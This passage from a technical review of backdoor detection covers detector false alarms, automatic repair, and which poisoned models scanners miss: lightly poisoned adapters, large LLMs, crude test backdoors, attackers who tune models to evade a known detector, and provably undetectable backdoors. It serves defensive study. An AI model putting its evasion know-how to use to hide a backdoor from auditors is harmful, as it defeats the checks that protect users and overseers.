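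The other 2,007 flagged models include 19 tampered ones, or 0.9%. This is about nine times the base rate, so failing to confirm a flag does not show that the model is untampered. Triggers based on meaning are especially hard to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs from their model with the Harry Potter backdoor, and only one was related to the backdoor. They sampled without the opening markers that Microsoft's scanner uses, so this was not a full test of that scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to the situation that triggers it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

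Some scanners put unconfirmed cases into a middle category. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds both an anomaly and a harmful action that goes with it. In a test on eight models, it gave all three backdoored models this label and none of the five clean ones. But it labelled all five clean models "suspicious". If a user has to investigate every suspicious model, all five are false alarms in practice.

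### The price of automatic repair

A user could also skip the investigation and try to repair every flagged model. *LoRA as Oracle* describes a system that does this for image classifiers. For each class, it trains a small adapter that pushes the network towards that class. A backdoored network already has a shortcut to the target class, so the adapter for that class should need only a small change, in a direction close to the existing weights. The system trains the adapters once with real images and once with synthetic ones, and treats the result as high-confidence if both runs pick the same class. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and trains the network to ignore it.

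The system raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean networks. The resulting unnecessary repairs lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and 4.7 at most. The maximum is low partly because the system rejects any repaired version that is more than 5 points less accurate than the original. Two other repair methods, NAD and I-BAU, lowered the accuracy of clean networks by 20 to 31 points on average when the researchers applied them without a detection step.

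A loss of 2.7 points may be acceptable for one network, but not across a repository. In a separate test on 89 backdoored networks, the two versions agreed on a class for 70%, compared with 25% of clean networks. If agreement triggers a repair, the likelihood ratio is only 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. Among 100,000 models with 100 tampered, the system would repair about 70 tampered models and make roughly 25,000 clean ones slightly worse. When the two versions disagree on a backdoored network, the system considers several classes for repair, but in the test on clean networks, disagreement meant no repair. An auditor who doesn't know whether a network is backdoored needs one rule for both cases, and also repairing on disagreement would damage more clean networks.

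Repair doesn't always remove the backdoor either. Even when the system identified the right class, the trigger still worked 20% of the time on average after repair, with a median of 10%. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. The hospital would therefore be safer replacing a flagged model with one from a source it trusts than repairing it.

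## Which tampered models are missed?

Checks and repairs help only with models that a detector has flagged. Misses are harder to study than false alarms, because a designer can train more clean models to measure false alarms but can't test a detector on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Published tests still show where many misses occur.

### Lightly poisoned models

Poisoning a network with fewer examples usually moves it less, so it is more likely to stay inside the clean range. An earlier example compared a narrow range of clean fine-tunes (standard deviation 1) with a wider one (standard deviation 2) at 5% false alarms. The table extends that example by assuming that the feature rises in proportion to the number of poisoned examples.

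| Poisoned examples | Rise in the feature | Caught, narrow clean range | Caught, wide clean range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | nearly 100% | 91% |
| 100 | 3 | 91% | 44% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 44% | 19% |
| 25 | 0.75 | 19% | 10% |

Widening the boundary has little effect on the most heavily poisoned models, but it roughly halves the detection rate for the others.

A higher threshold would also have missed some of the poisoned LoRA adapters that Lelle trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean adapters had an average score of 1.043 and a standard deviation of 0.011. Lelle's threshold of 1.052 caught all 30 poisoned adapters. A threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, at 1.065, would have missed the lowest-scoring one. A threshold three standard deviations above, at 1.076, would also have missed at least one adapter trained on 15 poisoned examples, but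 it would have caught an adapter trained on 50, which scored far higher, at 1.133.

Lightly poisoned adapters can still be dangerous. With 15 poisoned examples, or 2.7% of the training data, the trigger got malicious prompts past the adapter 31% of the time on average. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time.

However, the number of poisoned examples does not fully determine the score. One adapter trained on 5 poisoned examples scored 1.101 and another trained on 10 scored 1.113, both above the 1.079 average for adapters trained on 15. The triggers in these two adapters almost never worked, so Lelle's feature can flag an adapter that learned from poisoned data without gaining a usable backdoor.

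Lelle also tested the adapters' behaviour by putting about 40 different phrases in front of malicious prompts and recording how often each prompt got through. When none of the phrases shared a distinctive token with the trigger, this test missed six of the 30 poisoned adapters, but the weight feature detected all six. Each of those six had been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

TrojAI's official test sets left out weak backdoors, because the evaluators required each trigger to work well. Reese and colleagues describe two follow-up tests on models that had failed this requirement. In a question-answering round, detectors did nearly as well on the weak backdoors as on the strong ones, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. In a round with large language models, four detectors that had ranked the official models perfectly got widely varying results on 12 models whose triggers worked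 less than 95% of the time, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the results show that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee a good one on weaker ones.

How an attacker trains the model can matter as much as the amount of poisoned data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) varied the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. On one dataset, these changes cut a detector's accuracy from 100% to 0%. Unusually gentle or aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect, so a detector tuned to typical backdoors can miss stronger ones too. An outlier detector should do better on aggressive training, because such training ought to move a model further from the clean range, but the paper's headline result does not test this.

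In tests by Pasini and colleagues, MIST missed 34 tampered networks after a single update. Of these, 23 were face classifiers, for which clean and tampered updates overlapped most. MIST missed 10 of the 40 networks poisoned with SIG, compared with 24 of the 280 poisoned with the other seven attacks. SIG adds faint stripes to images without changing their labels, and correctly labelled images probably require the network to change less. The tests used the default settings for every attack, so they don't show how MIST's detection rate depends on the poisoning rate.

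### Large models and unfamiliar settings

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the inspector has a reference set, and that it does significantly worse on large, complex models. They attribute this to the spare capacity of a large network doing a simple task, which has many weights it hardly needs. A backdoor can spread across those weights without looking unusual, whereas its changes stand out in a network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task and has little room for a backdoor.

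This explanation is plausible, but the TrojAI rounds did not isolate the effect of size, because the task, architecture and triggers changed too. Small networks can also be hard to check. One team's detector, which summarised weights as histograms, had an AUC of 0.98 on agents that navigate a simple game world and 0.88 on object detectors, but only 0.67 on small networks that screen PDF files.

Lelle's study is a closer comparison, and Khilar cites it as evidence that weight analysis gets worse as models get larger. Lelle repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family, with the same task, trigger, LoRA rank and number of training steps.

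| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Poisoned examples per adapter | 15–24 | 3–50 |
| AUC of the feature that worked best at 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average rise from poisoning (in units of 10⁻⁶) | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation of clean adapters (same units) | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Poisoning raised the scores by 4.2 standard deviations at the smaller size but by only 0.25 at the larger one. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold that gives 5% false alarms would catch 99% of poisoned adapters at the smaller size and 8% at the larger one. Other features did little better. The best caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters when the threshold was set at the highest clean score.

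Most of the variation in scores at 7 billion parameters came from the random seed, which set the adapter's starting weights, the order of its training data and the choice of examples to poison. All adapters trained with one seed, whether poisoned or clean, scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, while all those trained with another scored between 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. Training more clean adapters would give a better estimate of this variation but would not reduce it.

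With only four clean adapters, the AUC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true value could be anywhere from chance to around 0.9. Part of the remaining signal may also have come from the seed, because nine of the 19 poisoned adapters used the highest-scoring of the three seeds that Lelle used for poisoning, compared with one of the four clean adapters.

Some of the larger model's adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, fewer than any in the main test of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but it doesn't explain the whole drop. In the three 7-billion-parameter adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time, yet their average score was 6.13, the same as the clean average. The larger model also learned the backdoor from less data, reaching a 66% success rate with seven poisoned examples.

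The smaller model's threshold of 10.52 would have missed all 19 tampered adapters on the larger model, where no adapter scored above 6.42. Recalibrating on clean adapters would remove the difference in scale, but the scores of clean and tampered adapters would still overlap.

The behavioural test transferred better. With its original threshold, it flagged all six poisoned 7-billion-parameter adapters that Lelle tried and passed the one clean adapter. However, some of the test's phrases shared a distinctive token with the trigger. When Lelle used a trigger that was made of common words and resembled none of the phrases, one of the test's two measures failed completely.

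Weight analysis can still work at this size. PEFTGuard, which learns from thousands of labelled adapters, remained accurate on a 7-billion-parameter model. The poison may therefore leave a pattern in a large model's weights that a single summary number can't capture. A designer with only clean adapters has no poisoned examples to learn that pattern from.

A change in the training recipe can also cause detectors to miss tampered models. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked well on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the type of trigger. TrojAI did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, so it provides no direct evidence about the largest models in use.

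### Tests with crude backdoors

Published detection rates may be too high if the backdoors in the tests are easier to spot than a careful attacker's. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the trigger made it answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe or write in a negative tone. Other models gave hostile responses whenever a particular person was mentioned. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, most often 10%. Each setup also had a matching model trained without them.

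Many of the backdoors had visible side effects. On TruthfulQA, the backdoored models scored between about 7.5 points below and 10 points above the matching clean models. Backdoors that stopped refusals tended to lower the score, while those that changed the model's tone tended to raise it. Average accuracy on three general benchmarks changed less, staying within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean models' accuracy.

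Some models also became easy to manipulate without the trigger. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 53% of harmful requests when a typical random token was added. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 45% with nothing added. In a post about the project, Hughes and colleagues write that simple backdoor training often damages models so badly that nobody would deploy them. They consider the cheap fine-tuning behind most such tests unrealistic.

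Identifying the trigger was much harder than detecting that a model had been tampered with. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens on each model, plus the planted trigger, which a real inspector could not be sure of including. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

Three methods that used the model's gradients to build a trigger found general-purpose strings that overcame the model's refusals, but never found the planted trigger. Looking for a change in the model's internal representation of refusal also did not help, because in most models it was almost the same as in the clean version. A more elaborate method, which measures how strongly a token weakens the link between refusal and the weights that produce it, recovered 42% of the triggers.

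ToxScreen tests trigger recovery, not outlier detectors, so it doesn't show how many tampered models those detectors miss. But it suggests that a detector could score well by recognising crude training. Suppose 80% of the backdoors in a test are crude, and the detector catches 95% of those but only 20% of the careful ones. Its overall detection rate would be 80%, which is a poor guide to how often it would catch a careful attacker.

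Matching clean models help rule this out but don't remove every difference. ToxScreen's clean models were not trained on the harmful answers used to train the refusal backdoors. A detector that separated the clean models from the backdoored ones might be detecting the effect of training on that harmful text rather than the hidden rule.

Weak test backdoors can also make a detector look worse than it is, because missing a backdoor that rarely works is much less serious than missing one that works reliably. The strongest negative-tone backdoor worked 8% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 5% in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

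Hughes and colleagues also tried to plant backdoors that left ordinary behaviour unchanged. In models other than the 8-billion-parameter ones, negative-tone backdoors worked on average 68% of the time with the trigger and about 3% without it. Refusal backdoors worked 9% of the time, compared with 39% under ordinary training. The 8-billion-parameter models lost roughly half their accuracy on general benchmarks. In some of these experiments, trying to hide the backdoor weakened it or damaged the model, though an attacker who spent longer adjusting the training might do better.

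### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows which statistic a detector uses can sometimes keep a model's value within the normal range. Khilar tested this against the method that identifies trigger tokens from weight changes. On eight models whose attacker had prepared for the method, it never identified the trigger. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. A different kind of attacker also evaded detection on all 16 models tested, although the backdoor no longer worked in four of them.

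These figures count failures to name the trigger. The related test, which flags whole models, could in principle still have raised an alarm. Evidence of tampering also remained in all eight models from the first attack, where the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined. A different way of combining those rankings might have found the trigger, but attackers would target that method next once it was published. Khilar had already broken three earlier rules for choosing which layers to read.

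Adaptive attackers affect misses much more than false alarms. An attacker who learns how the detector works can alter a tampered model to evade it, so a detection rate measured on unprepared attackers no longer holds. A false-alarm rate measured on suitable clean models still holds, because clean models do not change in response to the detector. A wide boundary makes evasion easier, because a tampered model can differ more from an ordinary fine-tune and still pass.

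Keeping the detector secret may help for a while, but anyone who can run it can check a tampered model before releasing it. Combining several features should make evasion harder if an attacker has to keep all of them normal at once. Designers have to measure how much harder by testing the detector against attackers who know the whole combination.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, whatever the inspector measures. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can build certain networks with a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. A test is efficient if its running time does not grow too quickly with the size of the problem. Any such test would flag tampered and clean networks at almost the same rate, so a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 5% of the tampered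 networks, and the AUC would be about 0.5.

According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two kinds of two-layer network that use random features, meaning that the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the second layer's. The proof also assumes that two mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Roughly, one is finding a hidden direction in noisy data, and the other is finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

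Later papers extended the idea to pretrained image networks. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that for one class of deep networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. All these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, which gives much more control than adding examples to a training set.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned data can't hide a backdoor in the same way. Kaneko treats the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x should switch the backdoor on and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a set S of training inputs according to V and trains a model on them. Let h(x) be 1 if the trained model shows the hidden behaviour on x and 0 otherwise.

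If the backdoor fails on at most a share ε₁ of inputs with the trigger and fires on at most a share ε₀ of the others, then h disagrees with V on at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of all inputs. For example, if the backdoor fails on 4% of inputs with the trigger and fires on 1% of the others, h is wrong at most 4% of the time. The attacker's training procedure has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples. An inspector with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

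Poisoned labels therefore can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the inspector's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem is to solve.

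The argument does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker controls both the labels and the randomness used to build the network. The argument also excludes attacks that tailor the training inputs to the secret rule. Most importantly for an inspector, it assumes a supply of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Kaneko points out that access to the weights does not provide these labelled inputs, and that the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has one.

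The trigger tokens found in weight changes are not quite the practical example of Kaneko's claim that Khilar describes, since Khilar's method has no labelled triggers and Kaneko's proof does not show that a learnable rule must change the weights in an unusual way. For example, Lelle's 7-billion-parameter adapters learned the trigger rule from poisoned data, but their weight scores barely stood out from those of clean adapters.
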